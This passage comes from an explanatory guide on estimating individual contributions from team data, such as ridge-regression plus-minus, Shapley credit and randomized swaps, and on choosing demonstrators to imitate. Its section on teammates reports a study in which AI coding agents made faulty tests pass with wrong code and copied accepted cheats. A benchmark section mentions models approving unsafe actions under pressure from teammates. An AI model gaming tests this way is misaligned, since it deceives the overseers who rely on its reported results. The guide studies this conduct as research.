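*Revisiting player contributions in regularized adjusted plus-minus models* (Grassetti, Lambardi di San Miniato and Mameli, 2026) instead uses one term for each five-player line-up. A team's expected output in a stint is the sum of its five players' non-negative contributions and a line-up effect, which may be negative. The model pulls line-up effects towards zero and estimates their typical size. If they are close to zero, the team's expected output is close to the sum of its players' contributions.

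The typical line-up effect in the NBA fell from about 4 points per 100 possessions in 2002–03 to about 1 point in 2022–23, and Grassetti and colleagues describe a modern NBA line-up as merely a "sum of individuals". In the 2018–19 Euroleague, Europe's top club competition, the typical effect was about 6 points. The best line-up of that season's champions, CSKA Moscow, had a lower sum of individual contributions than the team's next four line-ups, but a large positive line-up effect put it first.

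These estimates are very uncertain. The 95% interval runs from almost zero to 3.7 points for the NBA in 2022–23, and from 0.7 to 11.9 for the Euroleague. The recent NBA data therefore fit an additive model well, but they don't rule out sizeable line-up effects. The study also did not test whether including line-up effects improves predictions. It compared two versions of the model, both with line-up effects, and they fitted almost equally well. The reported gain is that coaches can read the results more easily.

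This result and that of Ghimire and colleagues could both be right, though they may seem to conflict. Ghimire and colleagues used NBA data from the 2010s, when line-up effects were small, but Grassetti and colleagues fitted each season separately. If good teammates improve a player's results in all his line-ups that season, his own rating absorbs the gain and the line-up effects stay near zero, so the gain shows up only when he gets different teammates.

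The difference between leagues may matter more to a developer than either result, because an additive model that works for the modern NBA could fail for kitchens or software teams, where people divide the work more strictly.

#### Rating players and combinations together

Josephs and Upton also proposed a method for rating players and combinations of players together. They represent a team as a hypergraph, a network in which one link can join more than two people. Their main method adds rows to the data instead of columns. Each full line-up has a row, and so does every smaller combination of players, with its total margin while those players were on the court together.

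This approach needs no extra unknowns, but it can't detect complementarity, because a combination's rating is still the sum of its members' coefficients. In the ratings for the 2021–22 Philadelphia 76ers, Joel Embiid is rated 14.1 and James Harden 8.9. The pair is rated 22.9, which is the sum of their individual ratings apart from rounding.

A second version gives each combination its own value and pulls the values of combinations that share many members towards each other. This does allow a pair to be better than its members' separate ratings suggest. Embiid and Tyrese Maxey rank second among the team's pairs in the first version but tenth in this one.

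Over ten NBA seasons, the first version agreed more closely with three of four established player ratings than regularized adjusted plus-minus did. The gain is limited because those ratings measure individuals, so agreeing with them doesn't show that a method can find good combinations of players. The study also did not test predictions of later games.

#### Starting from the sum of the members

*Lineup Regularized Adjusted Plus-Minus (L-RAPM)* deals with the shortage of data more directly. An NBA team uses over 600 line-ups in a season, and the average one plays only 25 to 30 possessions. The method gives each line-up a rating and adds the penalty

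λ × sum of (line-up rating − sum of members' ratings)²

This is the same shrinkage towards a prediction that helped with newcomers, with the sum of the members' ratings as the prediction.

The same idea works for cooks. Suppose luck typically moves a score by 3 soups, and pairs typically differ from their additive prediction by 1.5. The ridge regression formula then gives λ = 9/2.25 = 4. If Eli and Ivy have cooked together four times, the estimate is halfway between their additive prediction of 9.3 soups and their average of 6, or about 7.7. After 16 sessions with the same average, it would be about 6.7.

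In tests on the 2023–24 season, the method predicted points per possession better than raw line-up ratings did. The improvement was small for line-ups with several hundred possessions and larger for those with fewer than 50. For line-ups that had not played before, the method just adds up the members' ratings, and its error was about 5% lower than when predicting the league average for every line-up. The largest gain therefore came from an additive model, and the study did not test whether line-up terms improve on that model for the other line-ups.

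A developer with little data could estimate how well types of demonstrator complement each other, instead of estimating this for individuals. If recordings show that some cooks mainly chop and others mainly serve, there are only three kinds of pair to compare: two choppers, two servers, and one of each. This would reveal Eli's problem with Ivy from the records of other servers, but it would miss anything peculiar to the two of them.

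### A team of copies

If a developer fills both positions with copies of Eli, both cooks will try to serve. Eli's 18 soups with Hal are then a poor guide to how many soups the copies will make together. His 6 soups with Ivy, who also likes to serve, are probably a closer estimate.

Adding pair effects to the regression does not let us estimate how two copies of Eli would affect each other, because Eli would never have worked with himself even if every pair of people had worked together a thousand times. The additive model predicts a score for two copies only by assuming that each person contributes the same amount whoever their partner is. The nearest evidence comes from episodes in which two people with similar behaviour worked together.

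A rating can also be too low for this purpose. In a kitchen with a circular aisle where most cooks walk clockwise, a cook who walks anticlockwise would keep bumping into partners and get a poor rating, but two copies of that cook would never collide. A driver who follows an unusual but consistent rule at junctions could be underrated for the same reason.

Franzmeyer and colleagues tested teams of copies directly. In StarCraft, they selected the top third of agents by Exchange Value. The table shows average scores in three battle scenarios.

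| Scenario | Everyone | High-scoring episodes | Selected individuals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2s3z | 12.1 | 15.4 | 17.4 |
| 3s_vs_5z | 13.1 | 16.6 | 20.3 |
| 6h_vs_8z | 8.6 | 9.1 | 10.0 |

Selecting individuals gave the highest average in all three scenarios, although in the last its lead over selecting high-scoring episodes was only about one standard deviation across training runs. The researchers also simulated people drawing on a shared resource. With 12 agents in groups of three, copies trained on the top tenth left about four times as much of the resource as copies trained on everyone.

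These results suggest that copying good team members often works, but they are weaker evidence for copying a single star. An imitator that learns from dozens of agents may pick up several ways of working, and the oddities of any one agent matter less. The shared-resource simulation was also an easier test than a job that needs people to do different things, because the useful behaviour was restraint, which works well when everyone shows it.

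For such a job, the developer can train one imitator on Eli and another on Hal, as with partners whose contributions can't be separated using the data. This keeps a combination that is good according to the records, as long as the imitators are accurate enough to respond to each other as Eli and Hal do.

### When teammates change each other's behaviour

So far, each cook has behaved the same way with every partner, and only the effect on the score has varied. Behaviour may also depend on the team. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in AI agents that write computer programs.

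Each agent got a programming problem with a faulty test, which no correct program could pass. Agents were instructed not to tailor their code to the tests and to report any task they could not complete. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test required. In most experiments, the agents used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna model.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' work, which labelled each program as accepted or rejected. Among agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work, even though both groups used the same model.

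Models differed a lot in this respect. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Rejecting a cheat only partly protected against further cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them in the record cheated too.

This kind of influence does not add up across teammates. In another experiment, 44% of agents cheated even when the record contained no accepted cheat, because their instructions explained that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. One accepted cheat raised the share to 96%, and three raised it to 100%. The first cheater therefore had a large effect and the next two had almost none, but an additive regression would divide the effect among all three.

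Ratings can also reward the wrong agent. Suppose four agents work on such problems and the team score is the number of programs that pass the visible tests. If the record contains one agent's accepted cheat, the other three would together produce about 3 × 0.94 = 2.8 passing programs, compared with about 0.1 if they saw only honest work. The first cheater gets credit for the 2.7 additional passes that its teammates obtained by cheating, as well as for its own pass.

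If the score penalized cheating instead, the first cheater would get a very low rating, and the developer would rightly exclude it. But its teammates might keep good ratings because they were honest in most other episodes. The system would then learn from all their recordings, including those where they copied its cheating. Franzmeyer and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes each agent behaves similarly across episodes, and leave this problem to future work.

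A developer can check the assumption that contributions add up by comparing how each demonstrator behaves with different teammates. If a demonstrator cheats only after seeing others do it, the developer can drop those episodes and keep the rest. If two demonstrators have similar ratings, the one who behaves well even when teammates behave badly is the safer choice.

A teammate's effect can outlast the episode. When agents who had seen an accepted cheat got a new problem with an empty record, 70% of them cheated on it, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference shrank to 39% against 32%. A regression that lists only current teammates would not capture these after-effects, so it may need a column for previous teammates. Starting each episode with a fresh agent would reduce the after-effects.

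An agent can also influence its teammates for the better. When the record contained an unlabeled cheat, 54 of 84 agents copied it, but a warning from an honest teammate in the team chat cut this to 18. Once the system had accepted the cheat, most agents cheated despite the warning. An agent that posts such warnings helps the team partly by changing what others do, so an imitator would need to learn from its messages as well as its code.

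Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, so the size of the effect in ordinary work is unknown. But the results are a reason to test copies together as well as one at a time. If each of 16 copies has an independent 7% chance of cheating unprompted, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.93¹⁶, or 69%. If an automatic check then accepts that cheat and the other copies can see it, cheating could spread to most of the team.

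## Changing the teams on purpose

When a developer can decide who works with whom, a few well-chosen episodes can improve an estimate more than hundreds of ordinary ones. In the original 24 episodes of demonstrators A, B, C and D, the estimated gap between A and B had a standard error of 2.1 points. Another 800 episodes by the usual pairs, AB and CD, would leave it at 2.1. Eight more episodes, two by each of the other four pairs, would reduce it to 1.5.

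Planned changes can also remove the bias that comes from how people are assigned to teams and tasks, which extra data can't do. Managers may give good people the hard tasks, and coaches keep apart players who don't suit each other. If the developer assigns teams and tasks at random, good people are no more likely than anyone else to get hard tasks or weak partners.

### How many swaps are enough

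The simplest experiment is a paired swap. Dee cooks the same menu twice, once with Ana and once with Ben, and the developer subtracts one score from the other. Dee's contribution and the menu's difficulty cancel out, leaving the gap between Ana and Ben plus the luck in the two sessions.

If luck has a standard deviation of σ in each session, the difference between two sessions has a standard deviation of √2 × σ. Suppose the developer wants an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of δ, and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no gap. The experiment then needs

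number of paired swaps = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ²/δ² ≈ 15.7 × σ²/δ²

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detection.

| Luck per episode (σ) | True gap (δ) | Paired swaps | Episodes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 6 | 4 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 16 | 32 |
| 3 | 2 | 36 | 72 |
| 3 | 1 | 142 | 284 |
| 12 | 3 | 252 | 504 |

Halving the gap quadruples the number of swaps needed. The formula assumes the developer already knows σ. Estimating σ from the swaps takes about two more swaps, which matters mainly in the first row.

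Using the same menu for both sessions greatly reduces the number of sessions needed. If menu difficulty had a standard deviation of four soups and each cook got different menus, detecting a gap of three soups would take 44 sessions per cook instead of 16.

A developer who only has to pick the better of two people needs fewer swaps. If the true gap is three soups, the better cook would come out ahead after four paired swaps about 92% of the time.

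Spreading the swaps over many partners is better than repeating them with one. Suppose the gap between Ana and Ben varies from partner to partner with a standard deviation of three soups. Sixteen swaps with Dee alone would give an estimate of their average gap with a standard error of 3.2, because Dee may be unusual. One swap with each of sixteen partners would reduce the standard error to 1.3.

The partner should also know both cooks equally well. *Individual and Collective Performance Deteriorate in a New Team* (2022) found that Counter-Strike players and their teams both did worse after a player changed teams. If Dee has cooked with Ana for months and has never met Ben, part of Ben's deficit may come from their unfamiliarity. People also improve with practice, so the developer should toss a coin to decide which cook goes first.

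### Drawing teams by lot

Weidmann and Deming (2021), in *Team Players*, analysed 255 people randomly assigned to teams of three. They first tested everyone alone on memory problems, shape patterns, and finding a function's highest value. At each lab session they sorted people into three skill levels, and participants drew lettered balls from bags so that every team got one member from each level. Most people worked in four teams over two visits, and the study used 343 teams. Participants never saw the same problem twice.

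The researchers predicted each team's score from its members' individual skills. A person's "team player index" is the average amount by which their teams beat the prediction. Replacing an average member with a person who was one standard deviation higher on this index raised the team's score by 0.13 standard deviations.

Without the adjustment for individual skill, the figure was 0.24. This larger figure is closer to what a plus-minus rating measures, and it is usually the one a developer needs, because a good demonstrator may be skilled at the task itself or at working with others.

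Weidmann and Deming point out that one random assignment would not have been enough, because a team can beat its prediction because of one member or because those three people happened to get on. They also warn that with four teams per person, each person's index is noisy. Their experiment is therefore better evidence that people differ than evidence about who is best. On a code-breaking task they had left out of the calculation, teams with a higher average index did better, but luck could easily explain the difference (p = 0.19). Teams with at least one strong team player also did better (p = 0.04), but this was one of four versions of the index they tried.

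Part of the benefit may come from motivating others. In the memory task, most teams gave each member separate material to learn, so teammates couldn't supply each other's answers. People still remembered more when their teammates were good at reading emotions from photographs of eyes. A demonstrator who helps in this way may be less valuable to copy if the trained system will work only with other machines.

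*How Do You Identify A Good Manager?* (Weidmann, Vecci and colleagues, 2024) later applied the method to managers. The experiment put 555 people in 728 teams of a manager and two workers, with each manager leading four teams. A manager one standard deviation above average raised the team's score by 0.23 standard deviations. Managers therefore explain about 5% of the variance in scores (0.23² = 0.053), which implies a ridge penalty λ of roughly 15 to 18. After four teams, ridge regression would keep only about a fifth of a manager's average result, and it would take about 16 teams to keep half.

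The researchers also varied how people became managers. In about half of the sessions they picked managers at random, and in the rest they chose the people who most wanted the job. Teams whose managers most wanted the job scored 0.1 standard deviations lower than teams with randomly picked managers. A developer who lets demonstrators choose their own roles may therefore misjudge how well the whole pool would do in those roles.

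Some online games already assign teams almost at random. In *What Drives Team Success?*, Elbert, Kosse and colleagues (2025) studied Age of Empires 2, a strategy game that matches players by their ratings. They measured individual skill in solo matches, estimated which players improved their teams more than that skill predicted, and tested the estimates on separate matches. Good team players helped more in larger teams and in teams whose members had played together before. Friends can join a match as a group, so analysts should treat those groups separately.

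### Rotating people to connect groups

When a developer can afford only a few changes, a timetable is safer than a lottery, which may leave some people poorly connected by chance. Six cooks can all work with one another in 15 sessions, arranged as five rounds of three pairs. For n people in pairs, if everyone works with everyone else r times, the standard error of the gap between any two people is

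√(2σ² / ((n − 2) × r))

With six cooks, one full rotation and σ = 3, this is 2.1 soups. Four full rotations, or 60 sessions, reduce it to 1.1. The manager experiment used a similar timetable, and in its larger sessions nobody worked with the same worker twice.

If two groups never mix, someone from one has to work with the other before their ratings can be compared. Suppose Ana, a cook from a northern kitchen, works four sessions in a southern one. Comparing her with the southern cooks under the same conditions links the two sets of ratings. But every comparison between north and south depends on those four sessions, so its standard error cannot fall below 3/√4 = 1.5 soups, however long the kitchens' own records are.

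Ana may also work more slowly in an unfamiliar kitchen because she needs time to find the pans. If she makes two fewer soups a session as a result, the analyst will rate every northern cook two soups too low relative to the southern cooks. Sending a southern cook north for the same number of sessions produces the opposite error. The two errors cancel if both travellers slow down by the same amount, so an exchange is better than a one-way visit. Sending several cooks each way shows whether different travellers lead to similar estimates of the gap between north and south.

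### Rerunning an AI team without one agent

With AI agents, a developer can often run the same task again and change only one member. The difference reward of an agent i is

difference reward of i = score of the whole team − score of the team without i

Its main weakness is redundancy among team members. In a version of Shapley's glove example, suppose a programmer and two checkers earn ten points if the program works, and it works if at least one checker looks at it.

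| Agent | Difference reward | Shapley value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Programmer | 10 | 6.7 |
| First checker | 0 | 1.7 |
| Second checker | 0 | 1.7 |

Removing either checker alone doesn't change the score, because the other still does the same checking. A developer who concluded that both were useless and dropped them would lose all ten points. The Shapley value avoids this mistake because it also counts smaller groups, in which adding a single checker raises the score.

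However, exact Shapley values for a team of ten require evaluating all 1,024 possible groups, while difference rewards require only 11 versions of the team. Analysts therefore often sample orders in which the team could assemble and average each agent's marginal contribution over them. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) describes Shapley methods as often too computationally demanding for teams of language models, and proposes less demanding comparisons that can often be computed within a single run.

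Every version of the team also needs repeated runs, since a language model's output varies from run to run. If a team succeeds about half the time, detecting a drop of ten percentage points takes about 390 runs with the agent and 390 without, by the formula used for the cooks. Testing both versions on the same tasks reduces the number of runs needed if some tasks are much harder than others.

*Collaborative Multi-Agent Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of credit directly. Teams of three AI agents acting as specialists discussed patients with rare diseases. The researchers used each method to pick the most valuable contributions from 30 cases and turned these into written advice for teams working on other cases. The simple method in the table divides credit according to another AI model's scores for each contribution.

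| Credit method | Correct diagnosis ranked first | Correct diagnosis in top ten |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simple scoring | 39% | 75% |
| Difference rewards | 40% | 74% |
| Sampled Shapley values | 35% | 75% |

The researchers conclude that difference rewards better identify the decisive turns in a discussion. Shapley values tended to be higher for contributions that kept the discussion coherent, such as summaries of colleagues' comments, which help a little in many groups but rarely settle a diagnosis. That explanation is plausible, but the advantage over simple scoring is only one point. All three results depend on advice from 30 cases, and another 30 might have changed the ranking. Hu and colleagues partly blame noise from sampling too few orderings of the agents. That problem is avoidable with three agents, because there are only eight possible groups.

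Some methods named after Shapley actually use difference rewards. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) presents SHARP, a training method for a planner that hands out subtasks to worker agents. SHARP blanks out one worker's contribution, scores the result again, and credits the worker with the difference. The planner's credit is based on the average of its workers' positive credits. On four sets of questions, teams trained this way averaged 32.6% correct, compared with 30.8% for the best method without individual credit.

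During training, the share of workers that harmed the result fell from 5.5% to 4.4%, and the share that helped rose from 11.0% to 13.0%. The credit formula used in training also defined harm and help, so these figures partly measure how well the system learned to score well on that formula. About 83% of workers still made no difference. Some were probably useless, but others may have been like the two checkers, each able to cover for the other.

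Shapley values take little computation when the developer can work out a smaller group's result without running that group. In *Recursive Collective Intelligence*, He, Cai and colleagues (2026) had four agents search a collection of documents for contradictions. The team's answer was everything its members had reported, so the researchers could score any smaller group by leaving out the others' reports. Agents shared the credit for a contradiction that several had found, and each wrong report counted against the agent that made it.

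Before training, 33% of the reported contradictions were real. Training every agent on the team's score cut that share to 15%, because agents learned to report a growing number of doubtful cases. Training with Shapley credit raised the share to 58%, though the team still found only 9% of all contradictions. He and colleagues did not test difference rewards, which would have given neither agent credit for a contradiction that both had found.

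### Removal and replacement

Removing an agent measures something different from replacing it. Suppose a team of three agents solves 60% of its tasks. Without its checker it solves 50%, and with a cheap standard model as the checker it solves 65%. The original checker is ten percentage points better than no checker and five points worse than the substitute. A developer needs the first comparison to decide whether to have a checker at all, and the second to choose which agent to imitate in that role. The Exchange Value makes the second kind of comparison.

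Removing an agent also changes the team's size. The remaining agents have less to read and may have more work to do, so the score can change for reasons unrelated to the quality of the missing agent's work. *The Trace Is the State* (2026) points out that deleting an agent changes what every later agent receives, so the test measures the value of the agent's presence, not of what it wrote. To judge a single message, the developer should keep the agent and substitute another message it might have sent.

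The credit an agent gets also depends on how it is removed. SHARP blanks out the worker but keeps the other agents' recorded behaviour. If a teammate had already copied the worker's answer into its own report, the team may still succeed, and the worker gets too little credit. In *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?*, Yang, Mallick and colleagues (2025) propose replaying the recording up to the missing agent's first turn, then letting the other agents write new messages. The missing agent either does nothing or is replaced by a fixed reference model. They have not yet tested this method in experiments. It should measure an agent's full effect better than blanking does, but each comparison requires a new run, which adds randomness.

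### Giving every agent the same teammates

A developer can avoid most of the statistical problems by testing every candidate in the same team. The Collaborative Intelligence Benchmark, which *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* introduced in November 2026, does this for AI models by putting one model at a time into teams of two to five. One teammate follows a script of fixed lines and causes a problem, for example by pushing for an unsafe shortcut or withholding an important fact. AI judges classify the tested model's messages to decide which line comes next. The remaining teammates are always the same three AI models.

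The benchmark has 240 tasks, and each tested model attempts them in three versions. The model first works alone with all the information, then in a team where the scripted teammate behaves well, and finally in a team where that teammate causes trouble. The benchmark counts only the tasks that the model solves alone, so a failure in the final version is unlikely to mean that the task was too hard for the model.

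All 19 models did worse when the teammate caused trouble, by 20 to 47 percentage points. Models with nearly the same general ability differed by up to 11 points as teammates. Each model scored about the same on 80 private tasks as on the 160 public ones, so these differences are probably not just luck. The leading models passed at least 93% of the tests of refusing unsafe shortcuts and reporting misconduct, but only 45% of the tests of winning back an upset colleague. A developer should therefore look at scores on the skills a job requires, not only the overall score.

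Counting only tasks that a model can solve alone isolates teamwork, much as the skill adjustment did in the experiment with human teams. But the score then leaves out much of what a model contributes to a real team, so a brilliant programmer who is an average teammate may still be the best one to imitate.

### Control and realism

Tighter control makes a test less like the actual work. In the benchmark, models that resisted one difficult teammate sometimes approved unsafe actions in larger teams, where several members pressed them. A score with fixed partners also averages over very few teammates, so a model that happens to suit them will look better than it would with others.

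The best evidence that artificial teammates can still be useful comes from *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with AI Agents* (Weidmann, Xu and Deming, 2025). In the study, 249 people led six randomly assigned teams of human followers and also led teams of AI agents on similar puzzles. Each follower knew some of the clues, and the leader had to ask the right questions to put them together.

The correlation between leaders' average scores with humans and with AI agents was 0.81 after the researchers corrected for noise in both measures, and 0.69 after they also adjusted for individual skills such as logic and typing speed. Without the noise correction, the correlations were 0.67 and 0.52. These are a better guide to how well one test result predicts the other for a particular person. Leaders who used more positive language did better with human teams but not with AI agents.

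A sensible compromise is to screen many candidates with fixed partners, then test the best ones in randomly drawn ordinary teams. If their ranking changes greatly between the two stages, the developer should give more weight to the results from ordinary teams, provided there are enough episodes. For tasks such as driving, where a bad demonstrator could hurt someone, the developer should swap team members in a simulator.

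## Checking the ratings and choosing whom to imitate

Ratings that look sensible can still reflect luck or credit divided wrongly among demonstrators. A developer can catch many of these errors with four checks, starting with the easiest, and should run them before choosing whom to imitate.

### Predicting unseen episodes

The developer sets aside some recent episodes, fits the ratings to the rest, and predicts the scores of the episodes set aside. Those episodes should play no part in choosing the penalty or anything else in the model. Watts and colleagues followed this rule in their test on 16 NBA seasons.

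The ratings should at least predict scores better than a method that ignores who took part, but even perfect ratings may explain little of the variation in scores. Suppose, as in the earlier example of the newcomer and the veteran, that contributions have a standard deviation of 3 points and luck has one of 12. In randomly formed pairs, the members account for 2 × 3² = 18 of the total variance of 18 + 12² = 162, so perfect ratings would explain only 11% of it, and a developer whose ratings explain 8% has done well.

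### Predicting unseen combinations

Accurate predictions for familiar teams are no evidence that the ratings split credit correctly within those teams. The next table compares two sets of ratings for demonstrators A, B, C and D, who usually work in the pairs AB and CD. One set is correct, and the other splits the credit equally within each pair.

| Pair | Episodes | Prediction from +4, 0, 0, −4 | Prediction from +2, +2, −2, −2 |
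| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A and B | 8 | 14 | 14 |
| C and D | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| A and D | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| B and C | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| A and C | 2 | 14 | 10 |
| B and D | 2 | 6 | 10 |

The predictions differ only for AC and BD, which make up four of the 24 episodes, so an average over all episodes obscures most of the difference in accuracy. If luck typically moves a score by three points, the typical error on new episodes in the same proportions is 3.0 points for the correct ratings and 3.4 for the equal split. On AC and BD alone, the typical errors are 3 and 5 points.

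The remedy is to hold out every episode of one combination, fit the ratings to the rest, and predict the held-out score. If luck doesn't affect the scores, ratings fitted to the other five pairs correctly predict 14 for AC. But if the developer holds out both AC and BD, the remaining four pairs no longer determine the gap between A and B, and ridge regression with a tiny penalty predicts 10 for both held-out pairs. So a prediction can fail because too few people changed partners, not because the method is wrong.

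*Solitary movement style predicts collective foraging* (2026) gives a real example of good team predictions that reveal nothing about individuals. In one dataset, simulated foraging groups built from the actual members' traits predicted the groups' scores with a correlation of 0.55. When the researchers gave every member the group's average traits instead, the correlation was 0.54. The predictions would have been about as good if someone had swapped the traits of two members of the same group.

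### Comparing two halves of the data

The third check is to split the episodes at random into two halves, fit ratings to each half separately, and correlate the two sets of ratings. If the correlation is r, the reliability of ratings from all the data is about 2r/(1 + r). If luck and contributions are as above and teammates' contributions are well known, the correlation would be 0.67 and the reliability 0.80 for people with 64 episodes each, compared with 0.11 and 0.20 for people with four.

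Low reliability limits what else a developer can learn. The foraging study examined whether a tendency to follow some companions rather than others carried over between settings. In one of its three datasets, the reliability of that trait was only 0.09 to 0.12, so the researchers treated the question as unanswerable there.

Franks, D'Amour and colleagues (2016), in *Meta-Analytics*, developed related measures and applied them to 70 basketball statistics and 40 hockey statistics. Discrimination is the share of the differences between players in one season that is not due to luck:

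discrimination = 1 − average variance due to luck / variance between players

The luck estimates came from drawing each team's games at random, allowing repeats, and recalculating every player's figures. More than half of the variation in basketball players' three-point shooting percentages was due to luck. Hockey's raw plus-minus also had low discrimination, because teams score so few goals. In the example above, where everyone has the same number of episodes n, discrimination equals n/(n + λ), the share of a demonstrator's average that ridge regression keeps.

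Their second measure, stability, is high if players' figures change little from season to season once luck is removed. A club signing a player needs a stable measure, but a jury giving an award for the past season doesn't. Franks and colleagues add that luck and helpful teammates can fairly count towards an award but are noise when signing a player. Imitation falls between these two cases. The recordings are fixed, so it doesn't matter whether a cook is still as good today, but the imitator can't copy the cook's luck.

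A rating can pass these tests and still be useless. Franks and colleagues point out that a player's birthplace zip code would be perfectly stable and would distinguish players perfectly. More realistically, B may cook mostly with A in both halves of the data, so B's raw average is too high in both and the two halves agree. A rating can also distinguish people by their jobs rather than their quality. Rebounds and blocks distinguish basketball players well largely because tall players in certain positions get most of them. A developer should therefore calculate reliability separately for planners and executors.

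### Planting known qualities

Nobody knows the true contributions of real demonstrators, but a developer can invent some and see whether the method recovers them. The procedure keeps the real list of who worked with whom:

1. Give each demonstrator an invented contribution.
2. Calculate the score of every team that actually worked together, and add random luck.
3. Fit the ratings to these scores and compare them with the invented contributions.
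4. Repeat many times with new contributions and new luck.

With the four demonstrators' 24 episodes and luck of three points, least squares would rank A above B in about 97% of repetitions if A were four points better, but in only 68% if A were one point better. The developer should also try giving everyone the same contribution, to see how much the ratings spread from luck alone, and adding effects for particular pairs.

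Barrientos, Sen and colleagues (2019), in *Bayesian inferences on uncertain ranks and orderings*, ran a test of this kind with basketball line-ups. They drew plausible abilities for 78 players from five teams and for 167 players from ten, simulated new scores for line-ups that had actually played each other, and fitted three models to those scores. When the players' true abilities were similar, the two models with weaker shrinkage often produced orderings that contradicted the true order. The model with the strongest shrinkage stayed reliable by leaving most players unordered. Doubling the number of scores allowed more comparisons with fewer errors.

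Franzmeyer and colleagues checked Exchange Values against simulated cooks whose helpfulness they had set. When the data included every possible pair, the values closely tracked helpfulness. The average error grew as the data included a smaller share of the possible pairs. It was largest in anonymous data, where grouping similar cooks reduced it considerably. When the data included half of the pairs, grouping cooks by scores alone cut the variation in helpfulness within groups by about 89%.

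Those conditions made accurate estimates easier. The researchers used about 2,500 pairs, half of those possible among 100 cooks, and averaged ten runs for each pair, which removed much of the luck. A developer with 100 teams and one score for each should expect larger errors, and should run the test on those 100 teams.

### How much of a ranking to believe

Even ratings that pass all four checks rarely support a full ranking. Barrientos and colleagues fitted a model to the 2009–10 NBA season and drew 10,000 sets of player abilities that were plausible given the data. For the 20 players who finished the largest share of their teams' possessions, the ranking by each player's median ability did not occur in any of the draws.

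That sounds worse than it is, because 20 players can be ordered in more than two billion billion ways. A more telling figure is the 9% probability that the top three, LeBron James, Dwyane Wade and Kevin Durant, were truly the best three, in any order. This is about a hundred times the probability for a random guess, but a developer who imitated only those three would probably have missed someone better.

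Barrientos and colleagues suggest reporting only the comparisons that the data support. One set of comparisons had an 87% probability of being entirely correct, but it included little more than a few players, such as James and Wade, being better than Monta Ellis. A less cautious set, which placed James above ten of the others and Ellis below eleven, had a 34% probability of being entirely correct. A developer choosing a group of demonstrators doesn't need their exact order and can treat people near the cut-off as interchangeable.

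### Why the top of a list is overrated

The people at the top of a noisy list are there partly by luck, so their averages overstate their quality. This is called the winner's curse. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) explains that it also makes the usual standard errors misleading for the winner.

Suppose 200 demonstrators have 16 episodes each. Their contributions have a standard deviation of 3 points, and so does the luck in each person's average (12/√16 = 3). The table shows what happens if the developer imitates the people with the highest averages.

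| Share imitated | People | Their mean apparent contribution | Their mean true contribution | Chance that each truly belongs in that share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top half | 100 | +3.4 | +1.7 | 75% |
| Top third | 67 | +4.6 | +2.3 | 66% |
| Top tenth | 20 | +7.4 | +3.7 | 47% |
| Top twentieth | 10 | +8.8 | +4.4 | 40% |

In every row, half of the apparent advantage is luck. A stricter cutoff selects people who are better on average, but it selects far fewer of them, and a larger share are selected by mistake. *Invidious Comparisons* (Gu and Koenker, 2020) reaches a similar conclusion about selecting the top tenth. When ability is normally distributed and measurement error is as large as the differences in ability, even a rule that uses the exact distribution of ability may have no better than about an even chance of being right about each person it selects.

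Ridge regression with the earlier penalty of 16 keeps half of each average, which removes the exaggeration. If the developer sets λ too low, the top-rated people will still look better than they are. A simple safeguard is to choose people using half of the episodes and estimate their average quality from the other half. Zrnic and Fithian offer a correction that uses all the data and also works for a group of top candidates. It allows the candidates' errors to be related, as teammates' errors are.

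The right correction depends on what the developer wants to estimate, as *Valuing Winners* (2026) shows for experiments that pick the best of several options. Estimating how good the chosen demonstrator is requires a different correction from estimating how much the developer lost by not finding the best one.

### A threshold, weights or a probability

Franzmeyer and colleagues use a hard threshold. In their method, called EV2BC, the imitator trains only on the actions of demonstrators whose Exchange Value is above a number c:

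loss = − sum, over the recorded actions of demonstrators with EV > c, of log(probability that the imitator gives to the action)

The rejected demonstrators still appear in the recordings as part of the situation. If Ben passes the threshold and Carl doesn't, the system can learn from Ben how to work around someone who blocks the counter, without learning to block it itself.

A threshold treats someone just above c the same as the best demonstrator and ignores someone just below c. Each person's actions can instead be given a weight that rises with the rating. Suppose four people with equally long recordings have ratings of +4, +2, 0 and −2, and each weight is e raised to half the rating. The first person then supplies 64% of the training signal, and the others 24%, 9% and 3%. Weighting avoids an arbitrary cut-off, but the system still learns a little from the harmful demonstrator. It also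 reduces the effective amount of data to that of about two equally weighted people, by the usual formula (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights).

The developer can also select people by the probability that their contribution exceeds a bar. If a rating's uncertainty is roughly normal, this is

probability = 1 − Φ((bar − rating) / standard deviation)

where Φ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a given value. The veteran in the earlier example was rated +3.2 with a standard deviation of 1.3, and the newcomer +2.0 with 2.7. The veteran is more likely to be above average, by 99% to 77%. But the newcomer is more likely to contribute more than 5 points, by 13% to 9%, because so little is known about the newcomer.

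Henderson and Newton (2013), in *Making the cut*, recommend a version of this method for finding the top performers in a large group. In the 2013–14 NBA season, 13 of the 461 players who took free throws never missed, but about half of those 13 took four or fewer. Ranking by raw percentage puts players with few attempts at the top, while shrunken averages favour people with long records. Halfway through the season, Brian Roberts had made all 18 of his attempts. He ranked 12th by shrunken average and second by Henderson and Newton's method, and finished the season with the best percentage among regular shooters. This is only one player, but their method also did better in simulations based on the full season.

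Their method suits a search for exceptional people, but imitation usually depends on the average quality of the examples, so the ordinary ridge rating is a better guide. The probability is more useful for avoiding harm, so a sensible rule is to select people by rating and then drop anyone with more than, say, a 5% chance of lowering the team score by three points.

### How strict the bar should be

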